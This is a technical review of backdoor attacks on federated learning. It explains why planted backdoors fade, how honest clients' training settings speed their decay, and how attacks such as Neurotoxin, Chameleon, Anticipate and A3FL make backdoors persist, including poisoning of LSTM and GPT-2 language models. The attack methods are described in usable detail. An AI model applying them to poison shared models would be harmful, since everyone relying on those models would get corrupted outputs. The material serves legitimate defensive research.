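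*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) explicitly connects overlap to curvature. If honest clients hold correctly labelled inputs like the attacker's, the honest loss rises as the backdoor goes in, because the model gets those inputs wrong. Otherwise the loss stays flat, so attackers can choose unusual inputs to avoid raising it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) optimises the trigger to separate the attacker's task from the honest one, and reports high durability. The overlap explanation predicts this result, although a trigger designed this way may also produce a stronger backdoor to begin with.

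Wang and colleagues define a flat region by the size of the gradient, which gives a bound that holds even when the linear approximation fails. If the honest gradient is never longer than $g$ within some set of directions, one step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by at most $\eta g$ in those directions, so undoing a displacement of length $\ell$ takes at least $\ell/(\eta g)$ steps. For a displacement of length 1, a gradient of at most 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is at least 1,000 steps. The bound applies to the average gradient, and the randomness of small batches can move the parameters further.

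A backdoor can fade even if its trigger never appears in the honest data. Backdoors triggered by a white patch in the corner of an image do fade, although honest clients have no images with the patch. One example is the backdoor that the older attack planted in Liu and colleagues' digit-recognition tests, which used small white blocks as its trigger. The likely reason is that an image network has no separate weights for the corner patch. Its filters scan the whole picture, and the same ones respond to a white block and to an ordinary bright edge, so training on honest images changes them. Whether honest training erases a backdoor therefore depends on how much the backdoor and the honest task use the same parameters, and the similarity of their inputs is only a rough guide to that overlap.

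How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on how far training has progressed when it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that word backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. Early in training, they argue, the clients are all learning the same patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite the weights that encode the backdoor. Later, the clients' updates mostly cancel out, so the combined update is smaller.

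Convergence helps a backdoor survive mainly by ending the large changes in the rest of the network that would otherwise disrupt it. The survival is sometimes attributed to vanishing gradients, but in the linear model the gradient is zero at $w^*$ and $Hd$ at the backdoored model, $w^* + d$. If $d$ lies in a steep direction, honest training will still reverse it quickly, however well the model had converged before the attack.

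Honest training can reduce the curvature of the loss. In a two-class model trained on the usual logarithmic loss, each example contributes curvature proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so honest examples resist changes to the model's parameters about 25 times less at the higher confidence. However, an honest example that the backdoor causes the model to misclassify, such as a correctly labelled green car, produces a large gradient at any stage of training.

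A third influence is the size of the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that modern networks have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor with little effect on their main task. Their image model had 2.7 million parameters, while its 50,000 training images, with ten output scores each, impose at most 500,000 constraints. If the model fitted every image perfectly, the Hessian would have at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, leaving at least 2.2 million flat directions. Federated training rarely reaches a perfect fit, so this is an idealised count.

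Some experimental results agree with it. Lachnit and Karame compared ResNet20 with VGG17, an image network with about 74 times as many parameters. At a low honest learning rate, the longest 50%-lifespan was significantly longer in the larger network, but the difference shrank at higher learning rates. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not be the only cause. Sun and colleagues found that an attack on ten images faded faster than an attack on one, and suggested that the larger attack needs more room in the parameters. However, they measured the two attacks differently, using the model's confidence in the wrong label for one image and its misclassification rate for ten.

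A flat direction helps an attacker only if moving along it changes the output on triggered inputs, so spare capacity doesn't guarantee a lasting backdoor. In the simple predictor, a flat displacement $d$ satisfies $d \cdot x = 0$ for every honest input $x$. If a triggered input is a weighted sum of honest inputs, $d$ doesn't change the output on it either, so no permanent backdoor exists for that trigger, whatever the size of the model. Otherwise, a permanent backdoor is possible if training doesn't use weight decay, though the attacker still has to find a suitable displacement.

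### The one-coordinate argument

Zhang and colleagues motivate Neurotoxin with a simpler account of decay. They imagine an attacker's model that differs from the global model in a single weight, which the attacker has raised to a positive value. Honest clients may push that weight down in any later round. If the honest task uses the weight, each round has some chance of erasing the backdoor, so the chance that it survives falls with each round. For example, if each round had an independent 1% chance of erasing it, the chance of survival would fall to about half after 69 rounds.

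Zhang and colleagues combine this with an earlier finding that a small number of coordinates account for most of an honest gradient's length. If an attacker avoids those coordinates, honest training should be less likely to overwrite its changes. Neurotoxin uses this strategy, and its backdoors last longer, which suggests that the argument is at least partly right.

This account leaves out several things that affect how long a backdoor lasts. It treats erasure as all or nothing, but gradient descent usually only partly reverses the attacker's change to a weight. It also doesn't explain why honest clients would push the weight down. They do so if the attacker's value increases the honest loss, which depends on the curvature of that loss.

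Small gradients are an unreliable guide to curvature. A weight may receive small updates because the honest task doesn't use it, or because the task depends on it heavily and training has already brought it to its best value. In the second case, if an attacker moves the weight, honest training will push it back strongly. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, the gradient is 0 at $w = 0$ but 1 at $w = 1$.

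Considering one weight at a time also misses combinations of weights. Take the honest loss

$$F(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)^2 ,$$

starting from $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. Moving either weight alone raises the loss, so both seem poor places to hide a change. But if the attacker raises $w_1$ by 1 and lowers $w_2$ by 1, the sum is still zero, the gradient is zero, and honest training never undoes the change. If the attacker raises only $w_1$, training ends at $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. Half of the change survives, and training has moved a weight that the attacker never touched. Networks have many parameters that can compensate for one another in this way, so the safest directions for a backdoor need not line up with individual weights.

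### Catastrophic forgetting

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a similar loss in ordinary training, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns one task and then trains only on another often performs much worse on the first. The field of continual learning tries to prevent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe their attack as two-task learning, in which the global model trains on its main task in ordinary rounds and on the backdoor only when the server selects the attacker. Liu and colleagues also liken the decay of backdoors to catastrophic forgetting.

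The comparison is apt because both kinds of forgetting happen when later training changes parameters that an earlier behaviour relies on. The term alone doesn't explain why one backdoor lasts 20 rounds and another lasts 1,000. Even without relevant examples in later training, a network can keep a behaviour indefinitely if that training doesn't change those parameters.

Backdoor fading differs from forgetting in continual learning in two ways that limit the comparison. In continual learning, the later task is usually new to the network and causes large changes. After a backdoor attack, honest clients resume a task that the model may already perform well, so their updates can be much smaller. The second difference is that one network could often perform both tasks in continual learning, but a semantic backdoor can directly contradict the main task if honest clients hold correctly labelled examples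 of the trigger, and more capacity can't resolve that conflict.

The most important difference is who controls the later training. To preserve an old skill, a developer can mix in examples of the earlier task or penalise changes to the parameters it relies on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known penalty, estimates how sensitive the old task is to each parameter and penalises changes to the sensitive ones more heavily while the network learns the new task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried an EWC loss in their attack and found no improvement, probably because the attacker could apply the penalty only to its own training. The backdoor needs protection during the later rounds, when honest clients are doing the training and have no reason to use a penalty that preserves the backdoor.

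## How honest clients' training settings change the rate of decay

After the attack window closes, only the honest clients' training affects the backdoor, and the server controls how they train. Before the first round, it sends every client the same learning rate, number of passes over the local data (epochs), batch size, momentum and weight decay. In the linear model, the half-life of a slowly fading backdoor is inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the number of local steps per round. Changing these settings should therefore change how long backdoors last.

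Lachnit and Karame tested five of the honest clients' training settings against recent attacks and found that all five can make a backdoor fade sooner, most of them much sooner. Their results also cast doubt on some published claims that backdoors persist, because attack papers had often measured decay while honest clients were using very gentle training settings.

### A recursion for the attacker's loss

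Lachnit and Karame treat the honest clients as one group with loss $F_h$ and the malicious clients as another with loss $F_m$, the model's error on the attacker's examples. A low $F_m$ means a high ASR. A share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, honest clients train at learning rate $\eta_h$, and malicious ones train at $\beta$ times that rate. If each group takes one full gradient step per round and the server uses FedAvg, then

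$$F_m(w_t) = F_m\Big(w_{t-1} - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_h \nabla F_h(w_{t-1}) - \alpha\,\beta\,\eta_h \nabla F_m(w_{t-1})\Big).$$

Suppose the honest and malicious gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions. If a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and their learning rate is $\beta$ times the honest one, the model moves in the attacker's direction when $\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$. With 10% malicious clients, this means $\beta > 9$. The honest learning rate cancels out of this condition, so raising it hurts only an attacker who can't raise its own rate in proportion.

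To see whether attackers face such a limit, Lachnit and Karame simulated the recursion with a very small network. The network classified points in a square by which coordinate was larger, and the backdoor flipped the label in one triangle of the square. A higher honest rate raised the average malicious loss, and raising $\beta$ helped the attacker less and less. In their later image experiments, some attacks destroyed the model when the malicious rate was very high.

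The simulation averages the loss over 200 rounds with malicious clients always present, so it mostly describes how well the model learns a backdoor. During decay, $\alpha$ is zero and the recursion reduces to gradient descent on the honest loss, the case the linear model covers.

### What each setting did to the lifespan

For the main experiments, Lachnit and Karame trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round, so an average round included one malicious client. The attack began in round 1,000, when an unattacked model had reached 86% accuracy, and lasted 200 rounds. Training then continued for another 4,000 rounds.

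They searched 182 conference papers for attacks, narrowed these to 15 classifier attacks with public code, and took the four most recent. Besides A3FL and FCBA, they chose Chameleon, which alters how the network represents poisoned images internally, and DarkFed, which needs no data from the real task. They also ran a plain attack that only mislabels training data.

The experiments varied one setting at a time, separately for honest and malicious clients. For each honest value, the table shows the longest 50%-lifespan across the malicious values tested, which reflects the attacker's best tested response. The other settings stayed at common defaults: a learning rate of 0.1 that fell by 0.1% per round, two epochs, batches of 64, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005.

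| Change in honest setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Plain attack | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | −87% | −100% | −97% | −100% | −80% | −90% |
| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | over −91% | over −91% | over −91% | over −91% | −100% | −95% |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | over −70% | over −70% | over −70% | over −70% | −97% | −92% |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | −47% | −73% | −63% | −85% | −63% | −49% |
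| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | −96% | −70% | −100% | −62% | −70% | up to −90% |

The last column is a rough prediction. It assumes that each client has 500 images, the backdoor lies in directions of low curvature, and the backdoor starts equally strong in both cases. It also ignores the gradual fall in the learning rate.

**Learning rate.** A tenfold higher rate makes every honest step ten times as large, so a slowly fading backdoor should last a tenth as long. The measured lifespans fell by about that much or more. But the honest clients also trained at the higher rate during the attack, which made the backdoor harder to plant. The best average ASR during the attack window fell by 52 percentage points for Chameleon, 41 for DarkFed and 32 for FCBA. Some lifespans may have dropped to zero because the backdoor was never fully planted.

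A3FL gives cleaner evidence of faster decay, since its ASR during the attack fell by only 4 points while its lifespan fell by 87%. This isn't conclusive, because two backdoors with nearly the same ASR can differ in strength. A direct test would plant one backdoor and change the honest clients' learning rate only after the attacker had left.

The number of local epochs and the batch size together determine how many steps a client takes per round. With 500 images and two epochs, a client takes 6 steps with batches of 128, 14 with batches of 64 and 30 with batches of 32. With batches of 64, increasing the epochs from 2 to 20 increases the steps from 14 to 140.

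Small batches also make each gradient noisier, and Lachnit and Karame suggest that this noise acts as regularization, helping the network learn general patterns instead of memorizing examples. This could make a backdoor harder to plant, but they also expect a backdoor planted with small batches to be harder to remove, which could help the attacker. The number of steps alone could account for reductions as large as those they measured, and their experiments don't separate its effect from that of the noise.

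**Momentum.** Including weight decay, one local step is

$$v_s = \nabla F_h(w_s) + \rho w_s + \mu v_{s-1}, \qquad w_{s+1} = w_s - \eta_h v_s ,$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum, $\rho$ is the weight-decay coefficient and $v$ starts from zero each round. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a momentum of 0.99 can eventually make each step 100 times as large, compared with 5 times for 0.8. Fourteen steps are too few for most of that to build up. Over one round they have the effect of about 51 plain steps with a momentum of 0.8 and about 101 with 0.99. Doubling the honest push should roughly halve the lifespan, which is about what happened to A3FL, though the other attacks lost more.

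Weight decay gives the best evidence that a training setting can change how fast a backdoor fades, because it hardly interfered with planting the A3FL backdoor. The best attack success rate during the attack fell by less than 2 percentage points, but the backdoor's lifespan fell by 96%. Under the linear model, weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0001 would remove about 19% of a displacement in a flat direction over the 4,000 rounds after the attack, and a coefficient of 0.001 would remove about 88%.

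The settings vary widely in how much they reduce main-task accuracy. Raising momentum to 0.99 lowered it by up to 24.8 points, which rules that setting out for most purposes. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same accuracy as 0.05. For A3FL, Chameleon and DarkFed, more epochs lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, smaller batches by less than 1, and stronger weight decay by at most 2.4. For FCBA, accuracy fell by up to 6.3 points with more epochs and up to 6.2 with stronger weight decay.

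How much accuracy is lost by raising the learning rate depends on the task. When Lachnit and Karame tested FCBA on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by up to 20.8 points. A server with a difficult task may have little room to raise the rate.

### The learning rate that dropped as the attack began

In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) reported a backdoor that seemed barely to decay. Five of 100 clients attacked from round 1,900 to round 2,000, while the server capped the size of updates. When the experiment ended at round 3,000, the backdoor's attack success rate was still above 80%, while the rates for the four older attacks they tested had quickly dropped below 50%. They concluded that A3FL has a lifespan of over 1,000 rounds and that this challenges the consensus that backdoors in federated learning soon vanish.

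The paper gives the honest clients' learning rate as 0.01. Lachnit and Karame, who took settings from the published code wherever it disagreed with a paper, instead list a schedule whose formula gives a rate of 0.02 around round 1,500 and about 0.015 by round 1,900. When the attack starts, the honest clients' rate drops to 0.002, about a seventh of its previous value, and stays there while the experiment measures decay.

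Lachnit and Karame's rerun held the honest clients' learning rate at 0.02. This cut the 50%-lifespan by up to 79% and the mean ASR after the attack by about 42%. It also reduced main-task accuracy by up to 9.7%, so lowering the rate had a legitimate use. Developers often do so late in training because smaller steps let a model converge.

Faster forgetting probably explains less of the change than the rerun suggests. Lachnit and Karame left all the other settings alone, and the malicious learning rate they list for A3FL is also 0.002. Honest clients and the attacker trained at the same rate during the original attack, but in the rerun honest clients trained at ten times the attacker's rate, which would have weakened the backdoor before decay began.

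Still, the original lifespan depends on the honest clients' learning rate as well as on A3FL. It was measured with honest clients training at 0.002, and a server using a different rate should expect a different lifespan. The schedule is artificial because its timing depends on when the attack starts. A real server might well use a low rate near the end of training, but it wouldn't know when an attack was about to start.

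Neurotoxin's measured persistence has a similar weakness. Lachnit and Karame list a schedule for it that steadily lowers the honest clients' learning rate to 0.0001 at around round 2,000. Under the linear model, a slowly fading backdoor would last a thousand times as long at that rate as at 0.1. A lifespan measured from then on would therefore be a poor guide to how long the backdoor survives ordinary training.

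Lachnit and Karame ran attacks with their original settings and no defence. A3FL's backdoor lasted all 1,000 rounds of the test, Chameleon's lasted 312, FCBA's lasted 237, and DarkFed's had a lifespan of zero. The honest clients' learning rates listed for the period after the attack window are 0.002, 0.005, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively, so the backdoors lasted longest where the rates were lowest. The attacks are too few and too different for this pattern to prove much, but it makes the ranking of attacks by lifespan hard to trust.

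Comparisons within one paper are safer if all the attacks were tested against the same honest training. A3FL may well outlast its rivals under equal conditions, and it still lasted the longest of the four attacks under the stronger settings described below. Dao and colleagues found that popular attacks performed less well in their standardized benchmark than earlier papers had claimed, which is a separate reason to be cautious about published results in general.

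### A configuration chosen to resist backdoors

Lachnit and Karame then looked for one combination of honest clients' settings that would work against all four attacks. They left momentum at 0.9 and tried 24 combinations of the other settings, with and without each of four server-side defences. To save time, they shortened the attack to 100 rounds and the period after it to 1,000. They scored each combination on main-task accuracy and on the ASR during the attack, and kept those that no other combination beat on both.

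The configuration they recommend has these settings:

- a learning rate of 0.15, falling by 0.1% per round;
- 10 local epochs;
- batches of 32;
- momentum of 0.9;
- weight decay of 0.0005.

With no other defence, these settings cut A3FL's 50%-lifespan from at least 1,000 rounds, the length of the test, to 14. Main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but most of this loss was temporary. Accuracy averaged 86.8% over the rounds after the attack, compared with 86.9% under the original settings. The lifespans of Chameleon and FCBA fell from 312 and 237 rounds to zero.

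The A3FL result is less surprising given how much the honest training settings changed. When the attack ended, the honest clients' learning rate was about 0.05 instead of 0.002, and a client with 500 images took 150 steps per round instead of 14. With momentum included, honest training pushed the model about 500 times as strongly per round in a slowly fading direction.

The stronger settings lowered A3FL's average ASR during the attack by only 10.3 points, from 95.6% to about 85%. Anyone who used the model in those rounds would have had little protection, and almost all of the benefit came after the attacker had left.

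### Attackers who adjust their own settings

The server has to announce its settings to every client, so an attacker can see them and respond. The server can't easily prevent this by varying the settings across clients. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its settings at random, main-task accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six tests.

They therefore tested the recommended configuration against two kinds of adaptive attacker, one that chose the best malicious value for each setting separately and one that searched over all the settings together. Against the second kind, with no defence, the ASR was on average 31.3 points lower during the attack than under the original settings, and the mean ASR afterwards was 30.1 points lower. The A3FL lifespan of 14 rounds comes from an attacker of this second kind who also tried to limit the damage to main-task accuracy.

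However, both attackers were trying to maximize the ASR during the attack, not to make the backdoor last. An attacker who cared mainly about persistence might choose different settings. The experiments that vary one setting at a time partly cover this case, because they report the longest lifespan at any tested malicious value, but they don't cover an attacker who searches over all the settings at once for the longest lifespan.

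The average improvement also includes a case in which the ASR was low because the model had stopped working. Under the recommended settings with no defence, FCBA's enlarged updates reduced main-task accuracy to an average of about 12% during the attack, close to guessing among ten classes. Accuracy averaged only about 71% over the following 1,000 rounds, compared with 83.5% under the original settings. This damage would put off an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not one who is happy to cause disruption.

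Lachnit and Karame's configuration reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 under common settings, and they say it therefore adds little or no computation overall. But each client made ten passes over its data per round instead of two, so the total for each client slot rose from 494 passes to 1,640, more than three times as much local training. Communication falls by a third, which may justify the extra training for hospitals with good hardware. Phones that train only while idle and charging have less computing time to spare.

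### How far the results extend

Lachnit and Karame ran a regression over the experiments to predict the 50%-lifespan from the honest clients' five settings. It explained only about 17% of the variance, which suggests a weaker relationship than the table does. Learning rate, epochs, batch size and weight decay had statistically significant effects in the expected directions, but momentum did not. Batch size had the strongest effect.

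The settings could still matter a lot despite the low figure. The regression fits a straight line to each setting, but under the linear model of decay, lifespan varies with the inverse of the learning rate, so a straight line would fit badly even if that model were exactly right. The listed predictors also leave out which attack was running and how the attacker had set its own training, both of which affect the lifespan. The regression does show that a server can't use these coefficients to forecast how long a particular backdoor will last.

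The IBA attack was largely an exception to this pattern. It uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every input, much as researchers craft images to fool networks that have no backdoor. For every honest learning rate that Lachnit and Karame tried, at least one malicious learning rate gave IBA a lifespan of 4,000 rounds, the full length of the test. They suggest that the generated triggers can reach an ASR above 50% even on a model without a backdoor. If so, the lifespan doesn't measure decay. The mean ASR after the attack fell as the number of local epochs rose to 5, then increased with further epochs. Lachnit and Karame attribute this increase to overfitting, which makes a network easier to fool.

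The effect of the learning rate also held in other image networks. With FCBA on VGG17 and MobileNetV2, an honest clients' learning rate of 0.5 reduced the backdoor's lifespan to zero at every malicious rate tested. But these models are small by current standards; the largest, VGG17, has 20 million parameters. All the tasks were image classification, and Lachnit and Karame caution that the settings may have different effects in other architectures, such as the transformers behind language models.

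## How attackers make a backdoor last longer

An attacker has to make a backdoor durable before the attack window closes. One way is to store it in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Another is to choose a backdoor that honest training is unlikely to correct, because the triggered inputs are rare or because the model processes them like real examples of the attacker's target class. Papers that introduce such attacks report backdoors that last up to six times as long as ordinary ones. Independent tests have confirmed some of these gains, but others shrink or disappear when the conditions change.

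### Avoiding the parameters that honest clients change most

Neurotoxin adds one line of code to an ordinary attack. The malicious client looks at the last update to the global model and treats it as a forecast of what honest clients will change next. Let $T$ be the set of coordinates in which that update was largest, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient on the attacker's poisoned examples. At every local training step, the client replaces $\hat g$ with

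$$\hat g'_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in T, \\ \hat g_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so the backdoor has to form in the remaining coordinates.

The method depends on honest updates being concentrated in a few coordinates. Suppose an honest update has five coordinates, with values 4, 3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two account for 99.9% of its squared length. An attacker who changes only the other three keeps the backdoor in weights that honest clients move by only 0.1 per round.

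Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time, trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The server sampled 10 of 8,000 clients per round and capped the size of their updates. A malicious client took part in 40 rounds and trained the model to complete phrases such as "People in Athens are" with insults. After the client left, the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor's rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

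The lifespan was therefore about six times as long, which the paper calls "5X longer". Its abstract makes a more modest general claim, that Neurotoxin can double the durability of the best existing backdoors. The modest claim is the better summary of the results that come with numbers:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, insults about places, 40 attack rounds | 11 rounds | 67 rounds | 6.1 |
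| Reddit, phrases about roads, 100 attack rounds | 159 | 173 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one class mislabelled as another | 116 | 279 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled as another | 943 | 1,723 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets (60% threshold) | 278 | 416 | 1.5 |

Neurotoxin helped little on three of the paper's ten tasks. On two of them, film reviews and next-word prediction with the larger language model GPT-2, the ordinary backdoor was so easy to plant that there was little to improve. The third was recognizing handwritten letters and digits. On two further tasks, the backdoor faded too slowly for the researchers to measure its lifespan.

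The sixfold figure also comes from the shortest attack window tested, which was just long enough for the ordinary attack to reach an ASR of 100%. With a window of 100 rounds, the ordinary backdoor for the same group of phrases lasted 55 rounds and the Neurotoxin one 235, a ratio of 4.3. A longer window probably gives the ordinary attack time to plant a stronger backdoor, so choosing better parameters adds less.

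Neurotoxin helped most where honest clients would otherwise have erased the backdoor quickly. Shortening the trigger from three common words to one cut the lifespan of the ordinary attack's backdoor by more than half, but the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor only fell from 123 rounds to 122. Neurotoxin can store the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output somewhere other than the embedding of a common word, which honest clients update often.

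A test with random noise supports this explanation. When the server added a little noise to every parameter, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell 24%, from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell 41%, from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues argue that the noise affects the ordinary backdoor less because honest training already disturbs the parameters that hold it. The noise also disturbs the parameters that honest training barely changes, which removes part of Neurotoxin's advantage.

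### When avoiding those parameters should fail

Neurotoxin should gain little if honest updates are dense. If all five components in the earlier example were 1, avoiding two of them would leave the backdoor in the other three, which change just as fast. The attacker can't solve this by avoiding more coordinates, because the backdoor needs enough of them to work. In one Reddit test, the backdoor lasted 1 round when the attack avoided nearly half of the coordinates, compared with 78 rounds for the ordinary attack.

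The method should also fail if the important coordinates shift from round to round. The attacker sees the update from one sample of clients, but later samples will erase the backdoor. If this round's clients write about football and the next round's write about cooking, the mask protects against the wrong updates. Even a perfect forecast of later updates would not protect the backdoor from weight decay, or from honest clients restoring a weight that had barely been changing only because it was already at its best value.

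There is little data on how shifting updates affect Neurotoxin, and if anything it suggests that the backdoor lasts longer. In tests by Dai and Li, Neurotoxin lasted about twice as long when the clients' data were more uneven, although uneven data should make one round's updates a poorer guide to the next round's. However, with more uneven data, fewer clients may have held the kind of image that erases this backdoor, which could have outweighed the poorer guide.

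Some later attacks select layers as well as single coordinates. SDBA, which targets language tasks, identifies the layers best suited to a backdoor, then masks the largest gradient coordinates within them. This could help when nearly every honest client updates some layers heavily but leaves others mostly alone, as with the embeddings of rare words. Another attack plants the backdoor only in the few layers that matter most to the backdoor, but Dao and colleagues class this attack with those designed to avoid detection.

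### Choosing inputs that honest clients lack

An attacker can also make a backdoor last longer by changing the inputs it responds to, without changing the training method. The edge-case backdoors that Hongyi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020 use rare natural inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker labels as trucks. Honest clients have few such pictures, so their training rarely counteracts the attacker's label.

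Zhang and colleagues used the Southwest planes as one of their ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor faded so slowly that they couldn't measure its lifespan, which they attribute to each client holding almost no data related to it. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin roughly doubled the life of the same kind of backdoor, so combining rare inputs with rarely changed parameters can make a backdoor last longer than rare inputs alone.

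A backdoor that responds only to unusual pictures will affect few users unless the attacker supplies the inputs. Later researchers tried to make backdoors last about as long with less unusual inputs.

### Making triggered images resemble the attacker's class

Dai and Li tested which of the honest clients' data erase a backdoor. They used model replacement to make a CIFAR-10 model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one class of images at a time from those clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

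The ordinary cars are called interferers and the birds facilitators. An interferer looks like the triggered image but has a different label, so training on it undoes the backdoor. A facilitator has the attacker's label, and training on it can reinforce the backdoor, even though honest clients have no images of cars labelled as birds. This experiment is much stronger evidence for the overlap explanation of decay than the earlier comparison of green cars with striped walls, because it keeps the backdoor fixed and changes only the honest data.

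Their attack, Chameleon, exploits both effects by changing the network's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker first trains the part of the network that produces embeddings. For a triggered image with embedding $z_i$, it lowers the loss

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_s/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)} ,$$

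where $P$ contains the other images with the same label, $a$ runs over all other images, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The attacker has labelled the striped-wall cars as birds, so $P$ includes real birds. The loss falls as the triggered image moves towards the birds and away from everything else, including ordinary cars. (The full method gives extra weight to the attacker's class.) The attacker then freezes this part of the network and trains the final classifier as usual.

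Honest clients keep training the model to recognise birds. As long as the model represents a car in front of a striped wall much as it represents a bird, that training also maintains the backdoor. To erase the backdoor, honest clients would have to change how the model represents striped-wall cars, and training on ordinary cars does less to change this once the two kinds of car have separate embeddings.

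For the striped wall, Chameleon's 50%-lifespan of 1,106 rounds was almost four times that of the next best attack, at 283. For cars with racing stripes, it was 264 rounds against 70. Dai and Li suggest that the stripes are harder to represent consistently because their position and colour vary. They also tested other backdoors and distributions of data:

| Backdoor | Chameleon | Anticipate | Neurotoxin | Ordinary attack |
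|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle on black background, mildly uneven data | 661 rounds | 229 | 112 | 133 |
| Same, more uneven | 261 | 193 | 230 | not reported |
| Same, most uneven | 393 | 137 | 214 | not reported |
| Faint noise over the image | 184 | not reported | 60 | 40 |
| Patch that works on some classes only | 1,566 | not reported | 949 | 627 |

Chameleon's backdoor lasted longest in every row. The paper reports an improvement of 1.2 to 4 times, but with more uneven data the backdoor lasted only 1.13 times as long as Neurotoxin's. When the data are uneven, a malicious client may also have few images of cars or birds. Dai and Li assume that the attacker can then collect a small extra dataset containing both.

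Neurotoxin did worse here than in its own paper. Its backdoors lasted about 50% longer than the ordinary attack's in two cases, but 16% shorter for the bicycles. For the striped wall, the 40%-lifespans of the two attacks were nearly equal at 221 and 215 rounds. In a deeper network they fell to 7 and 13 rounds, while Chameleon's was still 567. These figures may understate how long Neurotoxin's backdoors can last, because researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to tune its rivals, but they don't support the claim that Neurotoxin generally doubles a backdoor's lifespan.

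The server's method also affected how long the backdoor lasted. FedProx is a version of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the global model. With mildly uneven data, Chameleon's lifespan on the bicycles rose from 661 rounds under FedAvg to 1,522 under FedProx, and it also rose at the other two levels of unevenness. This is probably because the penalty makes honest clients take smaller steps away from the backdoored model, so they erase less of the backdoor in each round.

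### Anticipating later honest updates

Neurotoxin forecasts honest training from the last update, while Anticipate, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2022, simulates it. The attacker tries to find an update $\Delta$ that works immediately and also after several more rounds of honest training. If $w^{(s)}(\Delta)$ is the model the attacker expects after $s$ further rounds, the idea is to minimise

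$$\sum_{s=0}^{S} F_m\big(w^{(s)}(\Delta)\big) ,$$

where $F_m$ is the error on the attacker's examples and $S$ is the number of rounds it looks ahead.

In principle, simulating the honest clients' training avoids a weakness of looking at one coordinate at a time. In the linear model, a displacement $d$ becomes $(I-\eta H)^s d$ after $s$ steps. An attacker with a good simulation could see which part of $d$ survives, including combinations of weights that offset one another. But the attacker has to imitate the honest clients without seeing their data, and the forecast will get less accurate the further ahead it goes.

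In Dai and Li's bicycle test with mildly uneven data, Anticipate's backdoor lasted 229 rounds, 1.7 times as long as the ordinary attack's. Anticipate fell behind Neurotoxin when the data were more uneven, perhaps because the attacker's data were then less representative of everyone else's. In the racing-stripe test, its ASR was still below 100% at the end of the attack window. Searching for an update that will survive later training may therefore make the backdoor harder to plant.

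### Optimising the trigger

Chameleon trains the network to represent triggered images like images of the attacker's target class. An optimised trigger achieves something similar by changing the images. An A3FL attacker adjusts its trigger patch to the current model and also tests it against a copy of the model that the attacker has trained to ignore the patch. The attacker looks for a pattern that still works on this copy, so that the trigger will survive even if honest training directly counteracts it. The reported lifespan of over 1,000 rounds comes from tests in which honest clients trained at a very low learning rate.

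Dao and colleagues suggest that attacks such as IBA, which generates a separate trigger for each image, produce patterns that resemble natural features of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If that class is birds, for example, and the trigger contains features that the model uses to recognise real birds, honest clients can't easily remove the model's response to the trigger without making it worse at recognising birds.

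*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* presents EDBA, an attack that optimises the trigger to separate the attacker's task from the honest one. The paper reports that EDBA's attack success rate stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds.

Optimised triggers can also work on a model without a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything, which is high enough for a 50%-lifespan to continue indefinitely. This still endangers users, but it is a weakness of the ordinary model, so counting it as persistence overstates the effect of the poisoning.

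### Training on combinations of trigger fragments

FCBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, divides the trigger into four parts and trains each malicious client on a different combination of them. Excluding the empty set and the complete trigger leaves $2^4 - 2 = 14$ combinations, so the attack uses 14 malicious clients. A model that responds to many incomplete versions of the trigger might keep responding to the complete one even if training by honest clients weakens some of those responses.

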